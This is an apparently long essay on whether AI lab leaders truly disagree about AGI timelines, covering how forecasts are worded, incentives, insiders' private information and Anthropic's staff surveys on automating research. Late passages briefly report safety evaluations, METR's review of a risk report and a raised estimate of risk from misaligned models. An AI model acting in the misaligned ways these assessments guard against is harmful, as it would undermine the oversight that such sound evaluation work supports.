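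That is better evidence, because the experts had little room to disagree about what counts as solving one of these problems. It shows that answers can vary widely even when the question is clearly defined. But the experts didn't all have the same information, so it doesn't show that people who do would also disagree widely. Evidence for that has to come from colleagues within one lab, whom a later section discusses.

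### How Anthropic's prediction hardened

A forecast also needs a probability, and most of the leaders gave none. Without one, people with the same forecast can seem to disagree. Suppose two people both put the chance of powerful AI at 20% by the end of 2027 and 50% by the end of 2031. One might say it could come as soon as 2027, and the other might say she expects it in 2031.

Anthropic and Amodei have stated their prediction with three levels of confidence. In October 2024 Amodei wrote in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", though it might also take much longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible* read the caveat as an admission that he had no clear timeline. In the March 2025 submission, Anthropic wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". On the web page announcing the submission, Anthropic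 wrote that "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, and credited this forecast to Amodei's essay, which had made a much weaker claim.

Someone who gives powerful AI a 10% chance by 2026 can honestly say that it could come as early as 2026, but "we expect" normally means more than 50%. The submission also states flatly that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Redwood Research took that to imply a probability of perhaps 80% by then, and so probably a fairly high one by the middle of 2027. But it noted that a person could believe the statement and still give only a 25% chance by early 2027.

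How far apart Anthropic and Redwood were depends on which reading is right. Redwood's estimate of 6% is odds of about 1 to 16. If Anthropic meant 50%, moving someone from Redwood's view to Anthropic's would take evidence with a Bayes factor of about 16. If Anthropic meant 25%, it would take a factor of about 5. Redwood used a single definition of powerful AI, so the disagreement is real on either reading, but an outsider trying to infer how strong Anthropic's private evidence was would get very different answers.

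Other writers tended to repeat the stronger versions. Sarma and colleagues quote Anthropic as predicting that powerful AI "will emerge" in late 2026 or early 2027, but the submission they cite reads "could emerge". In online notes comparing forecasts, Lockwood wrote that Amodei "expects superintelligence" as early as 2026, which changes both the verb and the milestone. In January 2026 Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI might be one to two years away but could also be "considerably further out". Axios described this as his "strong belief" that it would arrive within a year or two.

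Readers who know the leaders' forecasts mainly from headlines will tend to think Anthropic is more confident than its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has usually said he is. His statement to Patel in February 2026 is a better guide because he gave both a range of dates and a rough probability.

### What each speaker stands to gain

Sarma and colleagues observe that optimistic forecasts bring in funding and talent and make regulation seem urgent. Frontier labs badly want money and recruits. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the business plan in Anthropic's October 2026 share prospectus depends on using AI to improve AI. The company also told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this. An investor who thought self-improving AI was decades away would presumably pay less for the shares.

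A short timeline also helps a company lobby governments. In its submission to the White House, Anthropic followed its forecast with requests for tighter controls on chip exports, 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, and a government-wide search for federal work that AI could assist. Anthropic would benefit from all of these. But it also asked the government to build up its capacity to test AI models for dangers, and accepted that developers like itself should have to run such tests if the evidence showed critical risks.

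In 2026 Amodei went further and called for binding regulation of AI like that for cars, aircraft and drugs. It isn't clear that this call went against his company's interest either, since compliance costs can favour large established companies over start-ups.

Leaders can also benefit from predicting long timelines. Investors have more reason to fund LeCun's company, AMI Labs, if they believe that LLMs will never reach human-level intelligence. Hassabis's view that AGI needs new ideas as well as scale suits a lab with a long record of research breakthroughs. But Google can pay for his lab's work from its other businesses, so he has less need than Amodei or Altman to excite outside investors.

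### Words and costly acts

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* when the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. Cheap talk is weak evidence of what the speaker believes. Suppose an executive who expects AGI within three years has a 90% chance of saying so in public, and one who doesn't expect it has a 60% chance of saying so anyway, because it helps to raise money. A believer is then only 1.5 times as likely as a non-believer to make the statement, a ratio called the Bayes factor. An outsider who thought there was a 50% chance that the executive was a believer should raise that to only 60% after hearing the statement.

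Now suppose the executive does something that would be ruinous if AGI were far off, and that 40% of people who believe AGI is near would do it, but only 4% of those who don't. The Bayes factor is 10, so the outsider's probability that the executive holds the belief should rise from 50% to about 91%. An act like this is informative because people would rarely do it without the belief.

Investment is the most visible costly act. Sarma and colleagues put the annual AI spending of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta at more than $300 billion, and describe capital investment as bets by people with "skin in the game". The most ambitious project of the 1980s AI boom received about $500 million over a decade. By October 2026, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had committed to roughly $800 billion of computing, about six times the $131 billion it had in hand.

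But people who don't expect AGI soon might spend the money too. Sarma and colleagues suggest that a company may invest because it fears that a rival will get there first, or because it has few better uses for its cash. The data centres would also pay for themselves if demand for ordinary AI products kept growing. So the spending is good evidence that executives expect AI to be very valuable, but much weaker evidence of whether they expect powerful AI in 2028 or 2033.

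Investing too little can also make a forecast hard to believe. One section of Amodei's February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast was titled "If AGI is imminent, why not buy more compute?" The question is fair, but restraint doesn't prove that a forecaster is bluffing. A company has to pay for computing power whether or not the revenue comes, and buying a few years too early could bankrupt it. Restraint does count against anyone who claims to be certain, but a chief executive who gives even odds of powerful AI within one to three years also has to plan for it not arriving by then.

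A resignation can be more specific evidence of what someone believes. LeCun left a senior post at Meta and started a company that depends on his being right about LLMs. Few people who secretly expected LLMs to succeed would have done that. But his move is weak evidence of his timeline, because he disagreed with Meta about method.

A bet would be better evidence still, since both sides would have to agree on a definition, a deadline and the odds. Redwood's test for July 2027 could serve as the terms. Someone who gave powerful AI a 50% chance by then should accept even money, and someone at 6% should offer almost 16 to 1 against it, so any odds in between would look good to both. The bet would have to be large enough to matter to an executive with a fortune in AI shares. Prediction markets don't fully solve this problem. Sarma and colleagues warn that people with stakes in AI companies may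 trade to influence opinion about timelines, and that they can easily move long-range markets with few traders.

Even without a bet, a forecast with a near date puts the speaker's reputation at risk, and that reputation can be worth money. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists Amodei's reputation among the risks to its business and also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". I put less weight on that warning as evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe, because companies list dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and leaving one out can cost more than including it.

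### Why incentives do not show insincerity

A forecaster can profit from a forecast and still believe it. People who expect AGI soon have more reason than others to found or join an AI lab, so we should expect to find short timelines at the labs even if everyone there is honest.

Several of the leaders formed their beliefs before they had their present incentives, which supports this explanation. Amodei wrote down his view of scaling in 2017, before Anthropic existed. Legg published his 2028 estimate in 2011, when there was no AI boom to profit from. LeCun set out his alternative to LLMs in a 2022 paper, more than three years before he started a company to pursue it, and arguing for it made him unpopular at Meta.

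Incentives can still bias an honest person. Someone who spends every day raising money on the premise of a short timeline will hear the arguments for it more often, and may come to find them more convincing than they are. That is a reason to give their forecast less weight. But the disagreement is still real if the leaders believe what they say, even if their beliefs are biased. Incentives would make it unreal only by leading them to exaggerate deliberately, and I see no good evidence that this accounts for much of the gap between these leaders.

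### How much of the gap remains

The leaders still disagree by a few years about dates. By October 2026 Hassabis's range of two to three years overlapped with the one Amodei had given in February, as both included late 2028 and early 2029. Their definitions differ enough that either man could have the earlier forecast if both used the same one. Legg and Amodei would probably be two to five years apart if they were forecasting the same thing. The gap reaches decades only when someone is forecasting economic change, or when a headline compares one person's earliest plausible date with another's cautious latest date.

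The dispute over method is much harder to attribute to different definitions or insincerity. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* describes powerful AI as "likely similar to today's LLMs in form", whereas LeCun rules out human-level intelligence from LLMs. No choice of definition reconciles those views, and LeCun's career suggests that he means what he says. But since leaving Meta he may no longer see any frontier lab's unpublished results, so the sharpest remaining disagreement is between a current insider and a former one.

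## How equal the insiders' information is

The argument from insiders' disagreement works only if the leaders of different labs have comparable information. To be epistemic peers, they would also have to be equally good at judging it.

Two equally skilled doctors who reach different diagnoses from the same scan are peers, and each has some reason to wonder whether she is the one who is wrong. If one has also seen a blood test, they are no longer peers, even though they are still equally skilled. Their disagreement wouldn't show that the blood test was uninformative, because the test may be the whole reason they disagree.

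Two insiders can have the same evidence but differ in how well they assess it, or the reverse. A chief executive and a research scientist could read the same internal report, but only the scientist might notice that the experiment behind it was badly run. Evidence can also be equally good without being the same. If two labs each have one strong unpublished result, on different subjects, neither leader is better informed overall, but each lacks a result that might change her mind.

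### Which secrets the labs share

Much of the public evidence about insiders' knowledge comes from *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a May 2026 post by Buck Shlegeris and Anders on Redwood Research's blog. The judgements in it are Shlegeris's. He works outside the labs but talks to their researchers all the time.

Usually only one lab knows what an unreleased model can do. Shlegeris's two main examples are both from OpenAI, which finished pre-training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and kept o1 secret for about ten months. OpenAI had trained o1 to write out its reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before answering. Shlegeris counts the ten months from November 2023, when a project called Q* already existed, to o1's release in September 2024. For most of that time, OpenAI's leaders had evidence about this kind of reasoning that leaders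 of other labs could have heard only as rumour, if at all.

He thinks such leads have shrunk because competition pushes labs to release a model soon after they finish training and testing it. Anthropic had not released its model Mythos when he wrote, but it had published test results a month after its staff began using the model. Early access doesn't guarantee good predictions. ChatGPT's success surprised even the people who worked on it, and the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 was much better than most employees of American labs seem to have expected.

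Training methods spread more easily from lab to lab, because employees hear gossip about competitors and change jobs. When Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Nadella again in November 2025, his co-interviewer Dylan Patel mentioned that Anthropic had hired an entire reasoning team away from Google and that Meta had more recently hired another. Nadella said that Microsoft now employed someone who had done a lot of the later-stage training of Google's Gemini 2.5.

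The clearest case of a shared secret is the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how best to divide a fixed amount of computing power between making a model larger and training it on more data. According to Shlegeris, people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the laws before DeepMind published them, and knowing them would have helped an outsider predict AI progress. At least three labs therefore had the same useful knowledge while the public did not, which fits the premise that insiders have comparable information.

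The labs did not have equal information about o1's training method. OpenAI kept the method quiet, and Shlegeris has heard that it wrongly assumed the other companies already knew. If that is right, a lab's leaders can misjudge which parts of their knowledge other labs lack.

A reader who replied to Shlegeris's post believed that far more secrets flow between labs than from labs to the public. The reader found this hard to reconcile with the quality of *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and which Shlegeris thinks are not far behind the best closed ones. Perhaps their developers caught up by training them on the outputs of stronger models, perhaps the open models were worse than they looked, or perhaps the secrets didn't matter much. Only the last explanation would support the view that private knowledge is worth little.

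Experimental results, especially failures, are harder to learn through gossip than general methods are. Shlegeris believes that OpenAI's staff knew well before anyone else that scaling up reinforcement learning on long, many-step tasks would not be enough for massive gains in ability. People replying to *A Bear Case* had guessed that labs held private results of roughly this kind, but didn't know whether those results suggested faster or slower progress. On Shlegeris's account, this result was a reason to expect slower progress, so an outsider who assumed that OpenAI's secrets must favour short timelines would have adjusted their forecast in the wrong direction.

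Unfinished research may give insiders a longer lead. The reader who wrote about trade secrets also said that people inside a lab work on an idea for years before the lab knows whether it will succeed. Many of those ideas fail, so insiders who know about them can't be sure what will happen, but the reader still found the ideas far more informative than what people post online.

A lab's plans are also mostly private, though its suppliers have to know some of them. Nadella told Patel that Microsoft had been increasing the training capacity it built for OpenAI tenfold every 18 months, so Microsoft must have known OpenAI's plans for computing power in some detail. Other labs learn about such plans as contracts and construction sites become public. In October 2025, OpenAI disclosed in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* that it had contracted to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's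 cloud services.

Employees do not know all of their own company's secrets, because labs restrict some information to the teams that need it. Shlegeris estimates that a technical employee is more than halfway from a well-connected outsider to the company's chief executive in how much she knows. Employees learn about other labs much as outsiders do, by waiting for announcements and listening to gossip.

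### The estimate of 2.5 months

Shlegeris estimated the value of this information by imagining a crystal ball that shows him everything he would otherwise know some number of months from now. Supposing he only wanted information that would help make AI go well, he asked how far ahead the ball would have to see to be worth as much to him as a job at a frontier lab, with the access to private information that normally comes with it. His answer was 2.5 months, close to the median answer from the AI company employees he asked.

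He reached this figure by considering what employees know about safety, model capabilities and algorithms. He ranked safety first. Employees know much more than outsiders about how labs train models to behave well and what goes wrong when they do, and very little is public about how labs shape a model's character. Some employees told him that this knowledge had moderately changed their views about the danger of misaligned AI, while others said it had made little difference. He ranked capabilities second, since labs now release models quickly, and algorithms last, partly because outsiders can learn a lot about training from open-weight models.

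Shlegeris said he was not very sure of the figure and would like someone to do a proper survey. He was also considering a different question from the one about timelines, so a similar estimate for timelines could be higher or lower. Details of character training could matter a great deal for safety but hardly affect a forecast of when AGI will arrive, while the Chinchilla results would rank higher for timelines. And he was comparing an employee with himself, someone who hears rumours and occasional leaks. A person who relies on newspapers knows less to begin with and would learn more from the job.

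Access to one lab can be worth only 2.5 months of foresight even if the lab's secrets usually take longer to get out, because the crystal ball shows news from every lab. Suppose there are four labs, each ten months ahead of the public on its own work, and a month of any lab's work is equally useful to know about. An employee of one lab gains ten lab-months of information. A crystal ball that sees 2.5 months ahead also gives ten, 2.5 from each lab.

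Shlegeris doesn't think the labs are that secretive, and he says his figure is low partly because there are few important secrets. But the figure would be the same if the labs had many secrets and shared none of them, so we can't conclude from it that leaders of different labs know much the same things.

Shlegeris expects the advantage of working inside a lab to shrink for a while, as competition speeds up releases, and then perhaps to grow sharply. If AI systems started to accelerate one company's research, that company could pull ahead of its rivals and would face less pressure to sell its best models. It might keep them for its own research and release weaker ones, and there might be less gossip. Each month of lead would also represent more progress than it does now. If he is right, the leaders' information will become less equal when it matters most. Regulation could counteract this.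 Shlegeris mentions SB-53, a California law that requires labs to report to the state every three months on risks from models they use internally.

### What LeCun could see at Meta

LeCun has described his relationship with Meta's language models as much more distant than his old title suggests. As chief AI scientist, he might be expected to have seen everything the company had.

LeCun helped to found Meta's research division, now called FAIR, but stopped directing it in 2018 (Associated Press, 2025). From early 2023, a separate product group, the GenAI team, developed Llama, Meta's family of language models. The Decoder's *Meta AI's Yann LeCun says he played only an indirect role* quotes him as writing that he "has not been involved in any Llama", except for playing a very indirect part in the first version and urging Meta to release the second one openly.

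Meta's structure fits his account. In May 2025 a company memo placed Llama in a unit called AGI Foundations and left FAIR outside it, according to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025). Informal contact had probably weakened too. Fortune (2025) reported, in an article on LeCun's career, that more than half of the original Llama paper's authors left Meta within months of publishing it. Former employees told the magazine that FAIR was "dying a slow death" while the company favoured commercial teams.

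LeCun still heard some things. In an interview covered in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said that Meta's team had "fudged a little bit" the published results for Llama 4 by using different versions of the model for different tests. He also knew how angry Zuckerberg had been about it. But the fudging became public almost immediately after Llama 4's release in April 2025, so it hardly counts as private knowledge about AI progress. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that Zuckerberg created TBD Lab later that year to connect FAIR with the Llama organisation, and that the lab drew FAIR into its short-term goals. LeCun may therefore have been closer to Meta's language models in his last months there than in the two years before.

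Even with full access, LeCun would have seen the work of a lab that was behind. The Decoder reports that other models quickly overtook the Llama series and that Llama 4 failed to meet expectations. LeCun says Meta's product teams fell behind because they chose safe, proven ideas over the new ones his researchers offered. Someone who judged LLMs by Meta's internal results in 2025 would have had less reason to be impressed than someone at OpenAI or Anthropic.

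Since leaving, LeCun has worked at AMI Labs, which develops world models (Smith, 2025, Fortune) and does not train frontier language models. He has no publicly reported access to another lab's unpublished language models, so what he knows about them presumably comes from published work and from friends.

He does have private evidence of another kind. AMI Labs is building on V-JEPA, a design LeCun created at Meta that learns from video, and he will see its successes and failures before anyone at Anthropic does. LeCun and Amodei probably each know most about the approach they favour, so the premise that they have comparable information looks false. LeCun's doubts about LLMs are weak evidence about the strength of Anthropic's unpublished results, which he has almost certainly never seen.

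### What Microsoft could see at OpenAI

Nadella and Suleyman are a better test, because Microsoft had contractual rights to a leading lab's technology and depended on those rights. In May 2026, Nadella testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Microsoft had been "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development" to its partner and that he had wanted to be sure of access to the results, GeekWire reported from the courtroom.

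It is less clear how much Microsoft's executives saw in practice. In June 2024, Semafor's *Microsoft's star AI chief peers into OpenAI's code* reported that Suleyman had been studying the secret algorithms behind models such as GPT-4. People familiar with the deal told Semafor that Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's launched products but no right to look at its most secret research. The two companies prepared products for the market together, though, so Microsoft often saw them long before the public did.

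That autumn Suleyman asked OpenAI's staff on a video call to explain how o1 worked. *Microsoft's AI Guru Wants Independence From OpenAI*, an article in The Information, cites people who described the call as saying he was annoyed that OpenAI had not given Microsoft documentation of how it had trained the model to think before answering. o1 was already public, but OpenAI was still withholding the training method, its most valuable part, from its closest partner.

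The agreement that OpenAI announced in October 2025 set out broader rights for Microsoft. Microsoft's research rights covered the "confidential methods used in the development of models and systems" and models meant only for OpenAI's internal use. These rights were to "remain" until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The word "remain" implies that Microsoft already had them, which is hard to reconcile with what Semafor's sources said. The contract may have been broader than the sources thought, or OpenAI may have shared less than it had promised.

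A few days later Nadella confirmed to Patel and his co-host that consumer hardware was the only OpenAI intellectual property Microsoft lacked. The companies revised the terms again in April 2026. Microsoft kept a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. Microsoft's announcement (2026) doesn't mention the confidential research methods.

Microsoft also had little chance to test what it learned. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'* that, until October 2025, Microsoft's deal with OpenAI barred it from pursuing AGI on its own and capped the size of the models it could train. Suleyman's team could therefore read about OpenAI's methods but not try them at full scale. One of the readers who answered Shlegeris argued that people learn less from reading a lab's results than from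 running their own experiments.

Both men disagreed with OpenAI's leaders while they had this access. Altman claimed in late 2024 that AGI was possible on existing hardware, and Suleyman contradicted him that December in an interview described in The Verge's *Microsoft's AI boss and Sam Altman disagree on what it takes*. They disagreed partly because they defined AGI differently. Suleyman included physical labour and said that much of his scepticism came from the difficulty of robotics. He also thought AI could probably do most human knowledge work within five to ten years. His public view has since moved towards OpenAI's. A 2026 interview with him on The Verge's podcast was headlined *Microsoft's AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won't take your job*.

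Microsoft also had access in February 2025, when Nadella dismissed AGI milestones as "benchmark hacking". In June, The Decoder reported that Altman was suggesting AGI was within sight while Nadella was calling such talk hype. In November, Nadella told Patel that Microsoft needed to be ready for the "next five, six, seven, eight breakthroughs" on the way to superintelligence. He gave no date, though Patel mentioned 2040 as a hypothetical.

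But Nadella had a commercial reason to play down AGI. Under a clause dating from 2019, Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, cites a report that the companies at one stage tied AGI to profits of about $100 billion. While the clause was in force, the belief that AGI was close strengthened Altman's bargaining position and weakened Nadella's. By mid-2025 Microsoft was pushing to remove the clause, according to OODA Loop's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Willison concluded that the April 2026 agreement had ended it.

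Microsoft's executives knew more of what OpenAI's leaders knew than LeCun did, but not all of it. They probably knew a great deal about GPT-4 and its successors as products, and much less about the reasoning research that was the most important news of 2024. Their doubts are some evidence that nothing in OpenAI's near-finished models was overwhelming, but poor evidence about research that OpenAI may never have shown them.

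### When different secrets cause the disagreement

AI labs have some private knowledge in common, as they did with the Chinchilla results, but some of the most important knowledge has belonged to a single lab for most of a year. When insiders know different secrets, their disagreement can't show that those secrets lack value, because the secrets may be causing the disagreement.

Suppose the leaders of two labs both start by giving a 50% chance that AGI will arrive by 2030. The first sees an unpublished result that is four times more likely if AGI arrives by then than if it doesn't, and her probability rises to 80%. The second sees a different result that is four times more likely if AGI arrives later, and his falls to 20%. An outsider who had either result would be right to move as far. But outsiders who see only that two well-informed people are 60 percentage points apart may conclude that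 neither knows anything useful. If the two leaders pooled their evidence, and the results were independent, they would both return to 50%.

The leaders in this example have equally good evidence, but it isn't comparable in the sense the argument requires, because each has an important result that the other lacks.

A few months' difference in knowledge seems small beside forecasts that differ by many years. If Hassabis could see everything Anthropic knew, he might learn what he would otherwise have read in the news a few months later, and people don't usually change their timelines by a decade in that time.

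A few months of news does sometimes change a forecast by a year or two. Hassabis's range moved three to seven years closer in nine months of 2026. At that average pace, 2.5 months of news would move a forecast by ten months to two years. His even-odds date and Amodei's were about two to seven years apart at Davos, so different secrets could in principle explain the gap if it was only about two years. This calculation is rough and uses the leader whose forecast moved fastest.

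The reply is more convincing about disagreements that last. GPT-4, o1 and the Chinchilla results all became public long ago, and LeCun and Amodei still disagree about language models. If those secrets had caused the disagreement, publication should have narrowed it. New secrets have replaced the old ones, but to explain a dispute that has lasted for years, each lab's latest results would have to keep supporting what its leader already believed. That could happen to some extent, since a lab spends most of its effort on the methods its leaders believe in and is the first to see those methods succeed. But it is hard to think of any result that, known a few months early, would explain why one person expects powerful AI from LLMs within three years and another rules it out altogether. Different secrets could explain a gap of a year or two between the current heads of two frontier labs.

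## Disagreement among colleagues who see the same models

Two people at the same lab can use the same unreleased model, read the same internal results and hear the same gossip about rivals. If their AGI forecasts still differ by years, a secret held by only one lab can't explain the difference. Comparing colleagues is therefore a better test of the argument than comparing the heads of different labs, whose separate secrets could explain a gap of a year or two. Sarma and colleagues claimed in their RAND review that people in the same organisation do disagree in this way, but gave no evidence.

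Colleagues don't see exactly the same things. A chief executive hears about more projects than an engineer does, but the engineer may know one model far better after months of daily use. What each has seen may explain some of the difference between two colleagues' forecasts, though probably less than it does between people at different labs.

### Leaders who work together

Meta had the widest split. When Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence was in sight, LeCun, then his chief AI scientist, was still arguing that LLMs could not lead to human-level intelligence. Both knew that Llama 4 had disappointed that spring. Zuckerberg hired new people and spent more on LLMs, as if he blamed the team. LeCun blamed the method and left within months. Their reactions suggest that the same failure can fit opposite views of LLMs. But LeCun had little to do with Llama and Zuckerberg gave no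 date, so this isn't a clean comparison of two forecasts based on the same evidence.

Google's leaders disagree less. At the company's developer conference in May 2025, Alex Kantrowitz asked Hassabis and Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, whether AGI would arrive before or after 2030. Brin said before and Hassabis said just after, so their answers could be only months apart.

Legg gave an earlier date than either, with even odds by 2028, but his forecast was for minimal AGI. His dates for full AGI, 2031 to 2034, roughly matched the 2031 to 2036 that Hassabis gave at Davos a month later.

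During 2026, Hassabis shortened his forecast by several years, while Legg only raised his chance of minimal AGI from 50% to 65%. Both could follow Google DeepMind's unreleased models throughout the year. Legg may have changed his forecast less because the year's progress was roughly what he had expected since 2011. If so, the two colleagues reacted differently to the same progress because they had started with different expectations.

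Two of Anthropic's leaders seem to have shorter timelines than everyone else at the company. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's November 2025 analysis of Anthropic's forecast, said in a footnote that he knew of nobody at Anthropic except Amodei and Clark with timelines as short as early 2027. He thought many of their colleagues had timelines that were "only somewhat longer".

Greenblatt works outside Anthropic, and he didn't say how many employees' views he knew. "Somewhat longer" could mean one year or four. Amodei and Clark may also know things that most of their staff don't. Still, the remark suggests that a company's official forecast may not be the shared opinion of the people who work there. Greenblatt made the same point himself. If he is right, outsiders who deferred to Anthropic on this date were deferring to two people.

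### Sixteen employees on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic has also asked its staff a narrower question about a model they were already using. The company's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Automated tests used to show that its models fell short. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, did so well on most of these tests that they no longer ruled out that it had reached the threshold. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff instead, according to the model's *System Card* (2026).

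In the survey, Anthropic asked employees whether three months of improvements to scaffolding and tools would give Opus 4.6 a better than 50% chance of being a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it instructions, memory and access to other programs. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of Claude, but this time Anthropic deliberately included people from general research and from infrastructure and maintenance.

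Eleven of the 16 said such a replacement was unlikely within three months. Three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Some of these five had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with this one, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help, or reporting that it had made them only slightly more productive.

Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been judging an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low.

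METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, reviewed that part of the report. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), one of the five never directly answered the question, even in the follow-up. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and had counted the missing answer as a no. The accurate result was therefore 15 people below 50% and one with no direct answer. METR (2026) called the miscount a significant issue in its original review, then removed the complaint from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

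METR's larger objection was to the answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so employees who put the chance at 1% and 49% had to tick the same box, while those at 49% and 51% had to tick different ones. The count could therefore hide a large disagreement among the 11, or exaggerate a small one between the 11 and the three. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

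The wording may also have pushed answers down. Anthropic introduced the survey to employees as one of its main inputs on ruling the threshold in or out, and put the key question in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". It then followed up only with employees who had given high answers, and METR worried that they might feel more pressure in a conversation than on a form. METR found no sign of strong pressure, but it saw only summaries. Nobody questioned the 11, so any who had misread the threshold in the opposite direction would have gone unnoticed.

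METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI helps them. In a trial it published in 2025, experienced software developers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but mainly because of its own tests and the model's months of public use, and the survey alone would not have persuaded it.

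The 11-to-five split is therefore weaker evidence of real disagreement than it appears. These 16 people shared an employer, a model and a written threshold, yet some of them still answered a different question from the rest. Lab leaders who name dates for AGI on stage have much less in common to ensure that they are answering the same question.

The productivity estimates varied more. Employees reported that Opus 4.6 made them between 30% and 700% more productive, with a median of 100%. The people at both extremes could be right, because they may do very different work and so learn different things about the same model. Anthropic noted that its heaviest users may have jobs that are unusually easy to automate, while people who seldom use Claude can't judge it well.

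They did agree on some points. Nobody thought Opus 4.6 was a bigger step forward than Opus 4.5 had been. Participants complained that the model lacked "taste", struggled to revise a plan when it learned something new, and lost track of large codebases. Several thought it had enough raw ability for entry-level work, and had seen it finish a week-long task in under a day with some human help. They thought the remaining problems would take significant effort to fix.

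### Eighteen employees on Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic surveyed 18 people about its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four gave the model a 50% chance of becoming one after three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it talked to the respondents, as had happened before, but this time it did not talk to them.

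| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Staff surveyed | 16 | 18 |
| Thought it was already a replacement | 2 | 1 |
| Thought it might be within three months | 3 (over 50% chance) | 4 (50% chance) |
| Everyone else | 11 | 13 |
| Follow-up | With the 5 who gave high answers | None |
| Reported effect on productivity | 1.3 to 8 times, median 2 times | Wide range, average about 4 times |

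Five people gave high answers in each survey, even though Mythos Preview was a much stronger model. Staff may have come to expect more of an entry-level researcher as the models improved. The equal counts may also be due to chance, because with so few respondents, a different selection could easily have changed the result.

The employee who already saw the model as a replacement disagreed with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who judges whether a model has crossed the company's thresholds. After talking to employees and watching how research was going, the officer concluded that the model "does not seem close" to being able to substitute for research scientists and engineers, "especially relatively senior ones". They may again have disagreed partly because they applied different standards, since an AI system could replace a new recruit and still fall well short of a senior scientist.

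Anthropic settled some disagreements among its staff by checking their claims. In the first weeks of use, employees claimed several times that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic looked into each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a method that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledged that this process was biased, because it investigated only claims in the model's favour and so would have missed contributions that people underrated.

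The productivity figure caused an argument outside Anthropic. Staff estimates ranged widely, with a geometric mean (an average that gives less weight to a few huge answers) of about four times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that Anthropic had not published the question. "Four times" might mean that AI helps as much as giving everyone four working hours for every one they have now. It might also mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. That is a much weaker claim, because people give AI low-value jobs they would otherwise have skipped.

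Redwood's best guess for the stronger meaning was about 1.55 times, and it thought well-informed Anthropic employees would also say something closer to 1.5 than to four. If the true figure were four, Greenblatt would shorten his timeline forecasts by years. Much of the spread may have come from staff understanding the question differently.

Even people who accepted the figure could disagree about what it meant. Anthropic calculated that its overall progress was speeding up by less than two times, because promising ideas still have to wait for computing power to test them. It thought doubling the pace would take about ten times as much improvement in productivity as it had seen. Redwood Research thought making employees about five times faster would be enough. In its rough formula, the speed of AI research is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by computing power to the power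 0.45, so making labour four times faster makes research about 2.15 times faster. Redwood attributed two-thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to larger training runs, which gives an overall speed-up of about 1.75 times. For overall progress to double, labour would have to be 5.3 times faster.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that by August 2026 Anthropic saw signs that its models were getting faster at automated research. The company had also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that senior people at Anthropic had argued both for and against raising the estimate, and called the decision "genuinely contested". This detail came from Claude, whose criticisms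 of the report Anthropic called fair. The dispute was about danger rather than timelines, but it divided people with some of the widest access in the company.

### Interviews with current and former lab researchers

Anthropic's surveys cover only one company. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) covered several in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. In August and September 2025, they invited 182 AI researchers to an interview, and 25 agreed. Seven worked at frontier companies, defined in the study as xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Four were former employees of these companies, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or for non-profits.

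One topic of the 40-to-60-minute interviews was whether a fairly clear, continuous path leads to AI that automates AI research, or whether large obstacles stand in the way. Field and colleagues had Claude read the anonymised transcripts one at a time and classify each person's view. The current lab researchers mostly saw a clear path. The academics were more divided, and several saw major obstacles that would need new ideas to overcome. The four former lab researchers had mixed views.

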